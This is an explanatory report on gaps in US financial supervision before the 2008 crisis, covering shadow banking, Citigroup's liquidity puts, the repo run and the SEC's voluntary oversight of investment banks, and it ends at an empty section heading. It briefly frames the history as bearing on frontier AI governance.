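# Risks That Fell Between Financial Regulators Before the 2008 Crisis, and What They Suggest for Frontier AI

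## Who regulated what in American finance before 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–2009, the worst in the United States in more than 75 years, began with defaults on American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with limited or poor credit histories. *Financial Regulation* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, counted almost a dozen federal agencies, numerous industry bodies with supervisory powers and hundreds of state agencies overseeing American finance at the time. It also found that none of these regulators was responsible for assessing risk across the whole financial system. Large risks grew in places that each agency could see only in part or that no agency covered. This history bears on frontier AI, the most capable AI models, because the firm that trains a model, the firm whose computers run it and the firm that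 puts it to use answer to different bodies.

### The firms and their supervisors

A commercial bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw at short notice, and lends the money out for much longer. A thrift, or savings institution, does the same but mainly makes home loans. An investment bank helps companies sell securities such as stocks and bonds, trades securities itself, and relies on market borrowing instead of deposits. An insurer collects premiums and invests them until claims fall due. Many of the largest firms of all these kinds belonged to holding companies, which are parent companies that own the separate units of a group. A commercial bank or thrift needs a charter, which is a licence from a state or the federal government, and the charter determines its main regulator.

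The agencies arrived one crisis at a time. Jickling and Murphy (2009), in *Who Regulates Whom?*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, trace the oldest of them to the Panic of 1857 and the Civil War, the Federal Reserve to the Panic of 1907, and the deposit insurer and the securities regulator to the Great Depression. The thrift regulator came out of the 1980s, when thrifts failed by the hundred. Congress generally gave each new agency charge of whatever had just broken. The result, with GAO's counts of institutions for 2007, looked like this:

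| Supervisor | Main firms under it | What it had to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (1913) | Bank holding companies; nearly 900 state-chartered banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System | The soundness of banks, and their access to emergency credit |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, OCC (1863) | Nearly 1,700 banks with national charters | The soundness of national banks |
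| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, FDIC (1933) | Over 5,200 other state-chartered institutions; backup powers over all that it insured | Insured deposits and the fund behind them |
| Office of Thrift Supervision, OTS (1989) | About 820 thrifts, and the companies that owned thrifts | The soundness of thrifts |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC (1934) | Exchanges, securities brokers and dealers, mutual funds, companies that sold securities to the public | Investors, through disclosure and action against fraud |
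| Commodity Futures Trading Commission, CFTC (1974) | Futures exchanges and brokers | Futures markets, against manipulation, fraud and excessive speculation |
| State insurance departments | Insurers | Policyholders, by checking that insurers could pay claims |
| State banking departments | State-chartered banks and, in many states, non-bank lenders | The soundness of state banks, and borrowers |

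The right-hand column does not show how greatly the regulators' powers differed. Bank regulators could order a bank to cut back a type of lending or dispose of assets, and they could enforce the order by threatening to withdraw deposit insurance or seize the bank. They also set regulatory capital, the loss-absorbing funds that a supervisor requires a firm to hold against its risks. The SEC had no comparable control over risk-taking. It required companies that registered securities to disclose their risks, but it did not limit those risks. An SEC capital rule did limit brokers to $15 of debt for every dollar of liquid capital, but Jickling and Murphy point out that the rule was meant to make a failing broker stop trading while it could still pay its customers. They attribute the difference between bank regulators and the SEC largely to deposit insurance. The government took an interest in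 how banks used deposits because it guaranteed them, and it gave no such guarantee to people who bought securities.

### Functional regulation and the Act of 1999

From 1933, federal law kept commercial banking and investment banking in separate firms. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 ended the separation, so that one group could own a bank, a securities firm and an insurer. Congress relied on functional regulation, which divides supervision by activity, rather than creating a single regulator for such a group. The group's banking, securities and insurance units therefore answered to different agencies. According to GAO, this approach was meant to give consistent rules for each activity and to avoid requiring any agency to have expertise in all of finance. But a large loss in one unit can damage the others, and a regulator responsible only for the insurer has no particular reason to examine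 the securities firm in the same group.

Someone therefore had to supervise each corporate group as a whole, including its parent company and unregulated units, which is called consolidated supervision. The Federal Reserve had this job for groups that owned banks, and the OTS had it for most groups that owned thrifts. *Historical Review of "Umbrella Supervision"* (Greenlee, 2008), a legal history by a lawyer at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows how slowly and unevenly the Federal Reserve acquired the job. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 covered only companies that controlled two or more banks. Companies with one bank multiplied, and by the end of 1968 some 783 of them, existing or planned, held about $108 billion in deposits, more than double the deposits of the holding companies that the Federal Reserve supervised. Congress brought one-bank companies under the Act in 1970.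 Their growth was an early instance of what economists call regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under lighter rules while its economic substance stays the same.

The 1999 Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–102* (1999), kept the Federal Reserve as the group supervisor but limited its powers. For example, if the Federal Reserve wanted to know how much mortgage risk a group's insurance company held, it had to rely, as far as possible, on reports the insurer already filed with its state regulator. If it wanted a report that no other regulator required, it first had to ask the state regulator to obtain it. The Federal Reserve could demand the report from the insurer only if the state did not supply it and the report was necessary for one of a few purposes, such as assessing a material risk to the parent company or its bank.

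The Federal Reserve also needed specific grounds to send in examiners, such as reasonable cause to believe that the insurer's activities posed a material risk to an affiliated bank. It could not set capital requirements for an insurer that already met those of its state. It could order the insurer to change an unsafe practice only if the practice posed a material risk to an affiliated bank or to the payment system, and only if action directed at banks could not reasonably contain the danger. It could not avoid this restriction by ordering the parent company to give the insurer the same instruction. The Act extended these limits to the other federal banking agencies, including the OTS.

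The limits on group supervisors' examinations protected only registered securities brokers and dealers, investment advisers and funds, state-supervised insurers, and the commodities business of firms under the CFTC. A group supervisor could use its ordinary powers to examine any other subsidiary.

The purpose of the supervision was arguably the more serious restriction. Nearly all the tests in the Act concern danger to a bank inside the group, and thrift law had the same focus. Michael Finn, a regional director of the OTS, argued in his testimony, *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group* (Finn, 2010), that Congress designed the agency's power over holding companies to protect the thrift, and that the OTS never had authority over risks to the wider economy. The OTS had supervised AIG, the insurance group that the government rescued in September 2008, so its officials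 had an interest in reading their duties narrowly. Still, the text of the 1999 Act fits that reading fairly well, apart from its mention of the payment system. A group with neither a bank nor a thrift had no compulsory group supervisor, which the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, called "a significant regulatory gap" in September 2008.

### The safety of one firm and the safety of the system

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads until the financial system stops working. The system may not be safe even if every firm in it is, so having a regulator for each firm may not be enough. A small invented example shows why.

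Suppose ten firms each hold $100 of the same mortgage securities. Each borrowed $95 and put in $5 of its own, and lenders allow a firm at most $20 of assets for every dollar of its own money. The securities then lose 1 percent of their value. Each firm now has $99 of assets and $4 of its own money, which supports only $80 of assets, so it sells $19 of securities to repay debt. A single firm could do this with little effect on the price and would be safer afterward. But if all ten sell in the same week, there are too few buyers and the price falls by, say, another 3 percent. Each firm's original holding is now worth about $96 against $95 of debt. Its own money is down to about $1, which supports about $20 of assets, so it must sell nearly four-fifths of its original holding. Further sales on that scale would probably ruin all ten firms.

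No firm in the example did anything foolish after the first loss, and a supervisor responsible for any one of them would have approved its sale. Jickling and Murphy describe the problem as one of incentives. Every firm has reason to limit its risks to protect its own capital, but no firm will give up profitable risks to make a breakdown of the system less likely. An agency that oversees one class of firm is in a similar position, because the harm those firms do to others mostly falls outside its remit. The Federal Reserve was a partial exception. It had acquired a role in systemic crises, partly by default, because it could lend in an emergency. But its supervisory powers did not match that role. In March 2008 it committed about $30 billion to rescue Bear Stearns, an investment bank it had no authority to regulate.

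### Following one mortgage

A borrower who took out a subprime mortgage in early 2005 probably dealt with a mortgage broker. Brokers accounted for about 60 percent of subprime lending that year, compared with about 25 percent of prime lending. They answered mainly to state authorities. The Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer protection agency, was the main federal body that could enforce consumer law against them.

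The lender was probably not a bank. GAO looked at the 25 largest makers of subprime and other nonprime loans in 2006 and found that 21 were non-banks, which made 81 percent of the group's loans by value. New Century, for example, was the second-largest subprime lender when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, according to National Mortgage News' *Probe Faults New Century Management*. Non-bank lenders had to obey certain federal consumer and fair-lending laws, but federal agencies did not routinely examine them as they did banks, and left the independent ones to the states. The Federal Reserve could set standards for mortgage lending, including loans by non-banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress appointed to explain the crisis, called the Fed's failure to do so the "prime example" of official inaction.

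The lender sold the loan to an investment bank, which pooled it with many others and sold investors mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the borrowers' payments. By 2006, about 75 percent of subprime loans went into pools made by private firms rather than by the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The SEC supervised the investment bank's securities unit and policed what investors were told. At the largest investment banks, it also supervised the parent company, with the firm's consent. Hardly any rules governed the quality of the loans the bank bought.

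Some of the securities went into a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a security that pools other debts and pays its investors in order of seniority. No agency examined a CDO the way the OCC examined a bank. Many investors relied on credit ratings instead, and until 2006 no statute gave any agency authority over the firms that issued those ratings. Part of the CDO might then pass to a funding vehicle, a legal entity that borrowed short-term to hold long-term assets. The vehicle had no supervisor of its own, although the bank that set it up did.

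The last party in the chain was the seller of a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller, for a fee, covers the buyer's loss if a named debt defaults. In 2005 an investor who held the CDO's super-senior tranche, the layer that takes losses last, could buy such a swap from a subsidiary of AIG, which decided that December to stop selling them. State insurance departments supervised AIG's American insurers, and the OTS supervised the parent company because the group owned a small thrift. Finn acknowledged that the swaps themselves were unregulated.

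So at least one public body had some authority over nearly every firm in the chain, but none followed the loan all the way through it. A state official who licensed the broker could not see the swap, and the OTS, which could ask AIG about the swap, had no authority over the broker. GAO observed that pooling and selling loans rewarded volume over quality all along the chain, because lenders could pass the risk on to investors.

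### Four ways a risk can go unowned

The word "gap" is too loose because the failures in this chain are of quite different kinds. From here on, this report uses four working categories to distinguish them, which are not legal terms.

Authority is *missing* when no agency has legal power over the risk. The credit default swap is the closest to a pure case. Authority is *divided* when several agencies each have power over part of the risk but none has power over the whole, as happened with mortgages on their path from broker to swap seller. Authority is *chosen* when a firm can choose which agency regulates it. A company could come under the OTS by acquiring a thrift, and the OTS got most of its funding from fees on the firms it supervised. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that letting firms pick their regulators produced "a race to the weakest supervisor". Authority is *unused*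 when an agency has the power to act on the risk but doesn't. The commission accused the Federal Reserve of this over mortgage standards.

One event can fit more than one category, and much of the disagreement about the crisis is about which category applies. The commission maintained that the SEC could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital but did not, which would be unused authority. GAO described the same supervision programme as voluntary and held that the SEC had no authority to compel a firm to fix a problem. On that account the authority was missing, and the SEC's only sanction was to disqualify the firm from the programme.

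## How shadow banks did the work of banks outside bank supervision

The investment banks under this disputed SEC power were part of a larger system of firms that had no bank charter but did most of what a bank does. What a bank does is easiest to see in an ordinary thrift.

Suppose a thrift takes $95 from depositors, adds $5 from its owners and lends the $100 to a family for 30 years. The thrift is funding a 30-year loan with money that depositors can withdraw tomorrow, which economists call maturity transformation. It also performs liquidity transformation, because depositors can spend their deposits at face value, whereas the thrift would struggle to sell the loan quickly for what it is worth. Finally, it performs credit transformation, because the owners lose their $5 before depositors lose anything, which makes the deposits safer than the loan.

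A firm that does all this can fail even if it has made no bad loans. If many depositors want their money on the same day, the thrift must sell loans at whatever price it can get, so a depositor who expects this has reason to withdraw early. After the bank runs of the Great Depression, the government largely removed this danger with deposit insurance and easier access to loans from the Federal Reserve's discount window, a standing facility that lends to banks against collateral. This protection came with supervision and capital requirements.

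Shadow banking means funding long-term loans with short-term borrowing outside insured banks and without assured central bank support. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked in the United States before the crisis and explains that private firms sold the system its protections. Banks promised to lend to investment vehicles if their investors left, a substitute for the central bank's discount window. Insurers guaranteed securities against default, as a substitute for deposit insurance. These promises depended on the firms' ability to pay, and in a general panic many would come due at once.

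### From the loan to the money market fund

A bank makes, holds and funds a loan itself. Pozsar and colleagues describe the shadow banking system as doing the same work in as many as seven steps. The table lists these steps alongside the main supervisors.

| Step | Who did it | Where the money came from | Who supervised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the loan | Finance companies | Commercial paper and longer notes | States; also the Federal Reserve, if a bank group owned the company |
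| Storing loans | Commercial paper vehicles, called conduits | Asset-backed commercial paper | No supervisor of their own; bank regulators saw the sponsoring bank's guarantee |
| Turning loans into securities | Securities firms | Sale of the securities | SEC |
| Storing securities | Securities firms and some conduits | Repo and asset-backed commercial paper | SEC, for the securities firms |
| Pooling securities into CDOs | Securities firms | Sale of the CDO's tranches | SEC for the firm; nobody for the CDO |
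| Holding securities and CDOs | Structured investment vehicles, other vehicles, hedge funds | Commercial paper, notes and repo | Mostly no supervisor of their own |
| Supplying the cash | Money market mutual funds, other cash funds, securities lenders | Savers' and companies' cash | SEC for money market mutual funds; lighter or no supervision for some others |

The subprime mortgage described earlier needed new funding at each stage. The finance company that made the loan raised the money by selling commercial paper, which is short-term debt that firms sell to investors. A conduit could then buy the loan and hold it until there were enough loans for a pool, using money from its own commercial paper. The securities firm that pooled the loans kept the unsold securities in its trading book and funded them through repo, a form of short-term borrowing in which a firm sells securities and promises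 to buy them back.

CDOs bought the middle layers of those securities, which few other investors wanted, and funding vehicles borrowed more short-term money to buy some of the CDOs' top layers. Much of the short-term money came from money market mutual funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt and aim to pay back $1 for each $1 share on any day. So money that savers treated as cash ended up funding risky 30-year loans to households.

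Lower-quality loans needed more repackaging to get a top rating, so they went through more steps. As a rule of thumb, Pozsar and colleagues say that credit card and car loans usually needed three steps, while low-quality mortgages needed seven or more.

A single group could contain most of the chain while its units answered to different agencies. OCC (2010), which the agency prepared for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), describes the units of Citigroup, then one of the world's largest financial groups. The Federal Reserve and the states supervised CitiFinancial, which made subprime loans. The SEC was the main regulator of the American securities firm, which assembled CDOs. The Federal Reserve supervised another affiliate, which stored assets for the CDOs. The OCC supervised Citibank, the national bank, which guaranteed some of the funding. The group also had a London securities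 firm under the British regulator and, until October 2006, a separate thrift under the OTS. Only the Federal Reserve, as supervisor of the parent company, could see the whole group, and the Act of 1999 restricted how it could act on what it saw.

### Estimates of size

Pozsar and colleagues put the liabilities of the American shadow banking system at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with around $14 trillion for traditional banks. Their figure is gross, so it counts some borrowing more than once. If a money market fund lends to a vehicle that holds mortgage securities, the figure includes both the fund's loan and the securities, though both finance the same household borrowing. It also includes the debts and mortgage securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which many people would not call shadow banks. Pozsar and colleagues also give a lower net measure that removes some of the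 double counting, but they warn that it too is imperfect.

A narrower definition makes the system look much smaller. In *Shadow Banking*, a review of the research, Adrian and Ashcraft (2012) separate short-term shadow funding from longer-term funding. They estimate that the short-term part supported only about 10 percent of credit at its peak, but supplied as much as 45 percent of the broadly defined money supply in the early 2000s. The second figure probably matters more for the risk of a run, because a holder of a 10-year bond cannot demand early repayment.

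The best-known current figure is far larger and measures something else. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, gives a total of $256.8 trillion for non-bank finance in 2024, the latest year available, on its *Nonbank Financial Intermediation* page. Non-bank finance grew by 9.4 percent that year and made up 51 percent of global financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026).

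The total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds. Unlike the thrift, a pension fund that owns shares and owes pensions in 2050 has no short-term lenders who could suddenly withdraw their money, and a share fund with no debt passes its losses straight to its investors. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) therefore starts with the broad sector in 29 jurisdictions and then narrows to activities more likely to create vulnerabilities. Quoting the headline total as the size of shadow banking today overstates it, perhaps several times over.

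### Conduits and structured investment vehicles

A conduit buys loans or securities and pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured by those assets. The paper falls due within 180 days, and often much sooner. The conduit repays it by selling new paper, so it must keep finding buyers for as long as it holds the assets. The conduit is legally separate from its sponsoring bank, and the bank's creditors cannot claim the conduit's assets if the bank goes bankrupt. In practice, though, investors looked at the bank. Adrian and Ashcraft explain that rating agencies based a conduit's rating largely on the credit of the bank that had promised to support it.

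A structured investment vehicle, or SIV, held securities instead of new loans and financed them with commercial paper and notes lasting a few years. Its rating depended more on the quality of its assets and its funding plan. Banks sold SIVs backup credit lines, but an SIV's sponsor generally did not promise to buy all the paper if investors refused it.

Citigroup created the first structured investment vehicles (SIVs) in 1988 to move securities off its own balance sheet, and by 2007 it was the world's largest SIV sponsor. According to Wilmarth's *Citigroup*, a legal scholar's history of the group's near-collapse, its seven SIVs held about $50 billion of assets in December 2007. Only about 13 percent of that was in mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations, but the SIVs were still heading for default. Citigroup took their assets back onto its balance sheet to protect its reputation,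 and thereby stood behind $58 billion of their debt. It had no contractual duty to rescue them, so an examiner would not have found the obligation by reading the bank's contracts.

### Citigroup's liquidity puts

Citigroup's best-documented promises, however, were in writing. Banks normally sold the top layer of a CDO as long-term debt. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, describes how Citigroup's CDO desk adopted a design by Goldman Sachs and the German bank WestLB and sold that layer as commercial paper instead. This was cheaper because money market funds would buy it. But a CDO that would collect mortgage payments for years now needed new lenders every few days or weeks.

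Citibank covered this weakness with a liquidity put, a promise to buy the paper if nobody else would or if the cost of funding rose past a set level. Wilmarth reports that between 2003 and 2006 the group sold $25 billion of top-rated CDO tranches to vehicles that had such puts. Citibank typically charged $1 million to $2 million a year for a put on $1 billion, on top of the roughly $10 million the CDO desk earned for creating a CDO of that size.

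The capital rules made this attractive. A bank needed capital of at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets counted for less. An ordinary business loan counted in full, a sound first mortgage at half its value, and a security with one of the top two ratings at a fifth. For a promise to lend money later, the bank first multiplied the amount promised by a conversion factor, then applied the risk weight. In July 2004 the bank regulators set this factor at 10 percent for qualifying promises of a year or less to support asset-backed commercial paper. The version of the rule for thrifts, in the Federal Register (2004), also allowed the risk weight to depend on the rating of the assets behind the paper.

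| What the bank has | Amount after conversion | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of business loans | $1 billion | 100% | $80 million |
| $1 billion of sound first mortgages | $1 billion | 50% | $40 million |
| $1 billion of top-rated securities | $1 billion | 20% | $16 million |
| A put on $1 billion of top-rated paper, for over a year | $500 million | 20% | $8 million |
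| The same put, for a year or less | $100 million | 20% | $1.6 million |

A short put thus needed a fiftieth of the capital required for $1 billion of business loans. The top rating reduced the requirement by a factor of five, and the conversion factor reduced it by another factor of ten. The tenfold reduction is harder to defend, because if investors withdrew, the bank would end up holding the position for which the rules would otherwise have required $16 million of capital.

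On $1.6 million of capital, a fee of $1 million to $2 million a year is a return of roughly 60 to 125 percent. Before the 2004 rule, the standard factor for short commitments was zero, so they required no capital and this return could not be calculated. Under the new formula, all $25 billion of puts would have needed about $40 million of capital, while a 1 percent fall in the value of the CDO tranches would have cost $250 million. Citibank as a whole had $72 billion of equity at the end of 2006 and was not thinly capitalized by the standards of the time, but the desk that sold the puts could treat them as almost free.

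The Citigroup committee that approved the puts considered the chance that the mortgages would default but, the FCIC found, ignored the chance of a general market disruption. One internal document described a conflict of interest, because pricing the put low helped the desk sell more CDOs and collect more structuring fees.

The OCC knew about the puts but, according to the FCIC, focused on whether Citibank had a process for reviewing such products. An enforcement action over Citigroup's dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, had required this process. The action did not address how the puts could affect the bank's balance sheet.

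In its own account, the OCC defends the judgement that the puts were low-risk. It says they carried the highest ratings and resembled the support banks had long given to other conduits. It says the first CDOs with puts held good assets, and riskier subprime securities came in later. It also says it had limited power to examine the affiliates that assembled the CDOs, so its examiners did not know directly what loans the CDOs contained.

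That last point is fair, and it is a case of divided authority, but it does not explain everything. The OCC had about 50 examiners resident at Citibank from 2005, and they did not need access to the securities firm to ask how the bank would find $25 billion if the paper stopped selling. The rating did not show how it would. Citigroup's managers took comfort because investors could use the put only in a liquidity problem, not a credit problem. But investors who feared bad mortgages would decline to buy new paper, which turned the credit problem into a liquidity problem.

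This happened in 2007, and Citibank took on the whole $25 billion. On October 15 of that year, Citigroup told the public that its subprime exposure was $13 billion. In a letter, the commission's inquiry asked about the $55 billion figure that the group's directors saw instead, including $27 billion in liquidity puts and similar promises (FCIC 2010). In February 2008, the OCC wrote to the bank about how the positions had arisen. It found that the bank's risk managers had "insufficient authority or failed to exercise" the authority they had (OCC 2008).

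The vehicles had therefore transferred much less risk than their legal separation suggested. Investors who held a put had the right to sell the paper to Citibank, which recorded large losses on it. The government then invested $45 billion of new capital in the group and supported it with about $500 billion of guarantees and other help, by Wilmarth's count.

### Repo and the run of 2007–2008

Securities firms had less use for commercial paper vehicles and relied more on repo. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) gives an example. A firm sells a bond worth $100 to an investor for $80 and agrees to buy it back for $88. The extra $8 is 10 percent interest. The $20 of the bond's value that the investor will not lend against is called the haircut. If the firm fails to buy the bond back, the investor can keep or sell it. A company with $100 million in cash, far above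 the deposit insurance limit, could see this as the closest substitute for an insured account.

Before the crisis, haircuts on good collateral were tiny, so firms could hold large amounts of securities with very little of their own money. Suppose a dealer owns $1 billion of securities and lenders ask for a 5 percent haircut, so it borrows $950 million and puts in $50 million. If the lenders then raise the haircut to 10 percent, the same $50 million supports only $500 million of securities, and the dealer must sell half its securities or find another $50 million that day. At 20 percent, the $50 million would support only $250 million.

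Nothing in the example has lost value yet. But if many dealers sell at once, prices fall and force further sales, as with the ten firms in the earlier example. Lenders who see this have good reason to raise haircuts again or stop lending. Each acts like the early depositor, but asks for more collateral instead of cash.

Gorton and Metrick imagine a $10 trillion repo market with no haircuts. If the average haircut rose to 20 percent, the banking system would be $2 trillion short of funding. They test how far something like this happened using trading data on 392 securitized bonds and related assets, along with a separate set of repo rates and haircuts. Their haircut index, which averages nine classes of collateral and excludes Treasury bonds, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008. Lenders stopped accepting some classes of collateral altogether.

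Gorton and Metrick also examined why trouble in subprime mortgages reached bonds that had nothing to do with housing. They compared the extra interest that investors demanded on such bonds with an index of subprime prices, and with the gap between the rate banks charged each other for unsecured loans and a nearly riskless rate. This gap roughly measures how much banks feared each other's failure. The extra interest moved with the gap and not with the subprime index. This fits a run in which lenders lost confidence in banks as a whole, although they claim only a correlation.

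Their index gives every class of collateral the same weight, so a haircut of 100 percent on a rarely used type of CDO raises the average as much as one on a class that supported far more borrowing. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, measured dollar amounts instead, using data on repo loans from non-bank lenders to dealers. Repo against private asset-backed securities fell to nearly zero, as one would expect in a run. The drop was only $182 billion, which is small compared with the stock of such securities and the contraction in asset-backed commercial paper, but a few dealers bore a disproportionate share of the drop in repo.

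Both findings can be true, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave out loans between dealers and from dealers to hedge funds, where haircuts may have had a larger effect. A manager of two failed Bear Stearns hedge funds told the FCIC that the repo market "functioned fine up until one day it just didn't function". Gorton, Laarits and Metrick later examined quantities too, and found that the haircut on a type of collateral was related to how likely firms were to bring it to the Federal Reserve's emergency facilities. This supports the idea of a run, but does not establish the worked example's figure of trillions. Repo seems to have been decisive for particular dealers, but less important than commercial paper for the total supply of credit.

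The run on commercial paper had started earlier and reached more widely. In the summer of 2007 a mortgage lender that sponsored a conduit went bankrupt, and three other mortgage programmes put off repaying their investors. In August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from funds whose commercial paper it could not value. Covitz, Liang and Suarez, whose work Adrian and Ashcraft summarize, used records from the company that settles these trades and found runs on more than 100 programmes, a third of the market. Programmes with more apparent subprime exposure, weaker bank support or lower ratings were more likely to suffer runs. But some runs were unrelated to the programme's own characteristics, as one would expect when investors cannot tell good programmes from bad and leave them all.

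Private guarantees could not stop this, and public ones eventually replaced them. The Federal Reserve bought commercial paper and lent to securities dealers and to buyers of asset-backed securities, while the Treasury guaranteed money market funds. Pozsar and colleagues matched an official programme to every step of the chain. Shadow banks thus received much of the protection that banks had, after years without the same supervision.

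### Whether the system was out of the regulators' reach

Commercial paper vehicles depended on guarantees from banks, and bank supervisors had written the rules for those guarantees. This is a serious objection to the FCIC's claim, in its chapter on the origins of the crisis, that shadow banking operated "beyond the reach of the regulatory apparatus" that dated from the Depression.

A new accounting standard obliged banks to bring many of the conduits they sponsored onto their balance sheets, where the assets would have required capital. In 2004, the banking agencies let banks permanently exclude those assets when calculating required capital (Federal Reserve Board, 2004). The same rule tightened the treatment of short-term commitments by introducing the 10 percent conversion factor, where previously there had been none. The regulators therefore knew about the vehicles and considered the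 risk to the sponsoring banks, but required far too little capital against it.

The objection is therefore largely right about conduits and liquidity puts, and "beyond the reach" is a misleading description of them. The OCC could have demanded more capital against the puts or told Citibank to stop writing them. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2003 to 2009, later said that regulators had not done enough with the authority they had to contain the risks at Citigroup. The problem was as much unused authority as divided authority. Regulators arguably also failed to think beyond one bank at a time, since a capital charge that looks adequate for one bank's promise may be far too small when investors call on every bank's promise in the same month.

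The objection applies much less to repo. Bank regulators had not approved the borrowing of an independent investment bank, and there was no bank guarantee through which they could supervise it. The lender relied on the collateral and set the haircut itself. Also, not all shadow banks existed to save capital on bank guarantees. Pozsar and colleagues point to finance companies that served airlines or risky car buyers because they did it better than banks. The SEC was the agency with a claim to supervise the largest securities dealers as whole firms, but only because the firms had agreed to it.

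## How investment banks came under voluntary supervision

Those dealers belonged to the five large independent investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The SEC regulated each bank's broker-dealer, the unit that traded securities for customers and for the firm itself, but had no mandatory authority over the rest of the group. The 1999 Act let an investment bank request supervision of its whole group but did not require it to do so. Some of the firms also owned a thrift, which gave the OTS a claim to supervise the same parent company. In 2008 the heads of the SEC and the OTS were still discussing which agency was accountable.

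For other securities groups, the SEC relied mostly on paperwork. It expected 146 broker-dealers with parent companies to file reports on their groups. Nearly a third did not, and staff studied the filings of only six in depth, according to a 2008 audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*.

The five investment banks wanted a supervisor because of European law. The European Union's Financial Conglomerates Directive of December 2002 required an American securities firm with European affiliates to show that an American regulator supervised its whole group in a way equivalent to the EU's own supervision. EU supervision covered the ultimate parent's internal controls, capital, dealings within the group and concentrations of risk. A firm that didn't meet the requirement could face extra capital charges in Europe or have to put its European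 business under a separate holding company. AIG met the requirement through the OTS, but the investment banks turned to the SEC.

### The bargain of 2004

In June 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme. A firm that joined could calculate its broker-dealer's capital on more favourable terms, using mathematical models instead of the standard rule. In return, the parent company consented to supervision of the whole group. It had to report regularly on its finances, let examiners inspect its records and keep a documented system for controlling risk. It also had to hold enough liquid assets to last a year without new unsecured loans.

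The parent company calculated a capital ratio using the method of the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, and had to warn the SEC if the ratio was likely to fall below 10 percent. The SEC's Inspector General treated this figure as a minimum, but the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme, replied that parent companies had no capital requirement, only a duty to report the ratio. GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009) supports the division's reading, which makes the programme look weaker than the Inspector General's reading does.

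A firm could leave supervision because it had joined only by consent. The division said this caused tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose something stricter, but it also maintained that it had always had broad authority to make a firm raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. These statements can both be true, because consent gave the SEC real powers for as long as a firm stayed, and a firm that left would lose its capital treatment and need another supervisor that Europe would accept. The SEC's authority was weak, but probably not missing.

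About 25 people ran the programme when Bear Stearns failed. A team of three monitored each firm, mainly through meetings and the firm's own filings. The OCC's resident team at Citibank was far larger. Another seven people were responsible for inspections. Their office had no head, and as of mid-September 2008 they had completed no inspections in the 18 months since their division took over the job.

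That handover left a gap inside the SEC. The previous inspection office had found problems at Bear Stearns, including a failure to keep its internal auditors' working papers. After March 2007 the old office stopped following up on its findings because the job had moved, while the division regarded them as the old office's responsibility. The division said it had made sure the firm resolved the important problems, but the SEC Office of Inspector General found that the division had relied on the firm's assurances.

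### What the supervisors saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, joined in November 2005. The SEC approved it before finishing the inspection that was supposed to inform the decision, as it did for four of the five firms. SEC staff already knew that the firm's mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits.

SEC staff made no effort to limit Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings. The division supervising the firm argued that the SEC had no business dictating the firm's strategy and needed only to check that it measured and controlled its risks. But the division also said it had previously told firms in the programme to cut concentrated exposures, such as lending to particular governments. If so, it could at least have tried to do the same with Bear Stearns's mortgages.

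Bear Stearns was not measuring and controlling its mortgage risks well either. Its risk managers specialized in exotic derivatives while the business was moving into mortgages. Its model reviewers sat at the same desk as the traders, which made it easier for the two groups to talk but harder for the reviewers to be independent. Key risk managers left at critical times, and the review of the mortgage models was unfinished when the firm collapsed. The division replied that Bear Stearns had responded to staff concerns with action plans, completed some model reviews and hired a new head of model validation in September 2007. By then the firm had been writing down mortgage assets for more than half a year.

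Albert Kyle, a finance professor who reviewed the staff's memoranda for the Inspector General, concluded that in 2006 the staff had identified precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis within a year. They had seen these risks in a troubled subsidiary of Bear Stearns, but they did not get the firm to test itself against a collapse of the mortgage market or to reduce its subprime exposure. Bear Stearns did not develop a scenario for a housing-led recession until late 2007, when its mortgage assets had become hard to sell.

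In June 2007 two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed. The firm had lent to one of them through repo, with mortgage assets as collateral. Once the fund had no other means of repaying, Bear Stearns took the loss if the collateral fell in value, while the fund's investors would still benefit if it rose. This left Bear Stearns in a worse position than if it had owned the assets outright. Kyle argued that it should have held at least as much capital as an owner would. The division answered that the collateral was worth more than the loan and that the Basel standards did not require that much capital. Bear Stearns later took over much of the portfolio and wrote down its value.

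Investors learned little of this from the SEC's review of Bear Stearns's annual report. The firm filed the report in February 2007, and that September another SEC division asked for more detail on its subprime exposure. After several extensions, the firm replied on January 31, 2008. The SEC finished reviewing the reply on April 2, more than two weeks after the firm collapsed.

Other agencies, like the SEC, noticed weaknesses and achieved little. GAO reviewed examination records from a limited number of large institutions and found that regulators had identified many faults in risk management before the crisis. It also found that bank regulators focused on whether a firm was sound, while the SEC tended to focus on whether it followed securities rules.

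### The loss of repo funding

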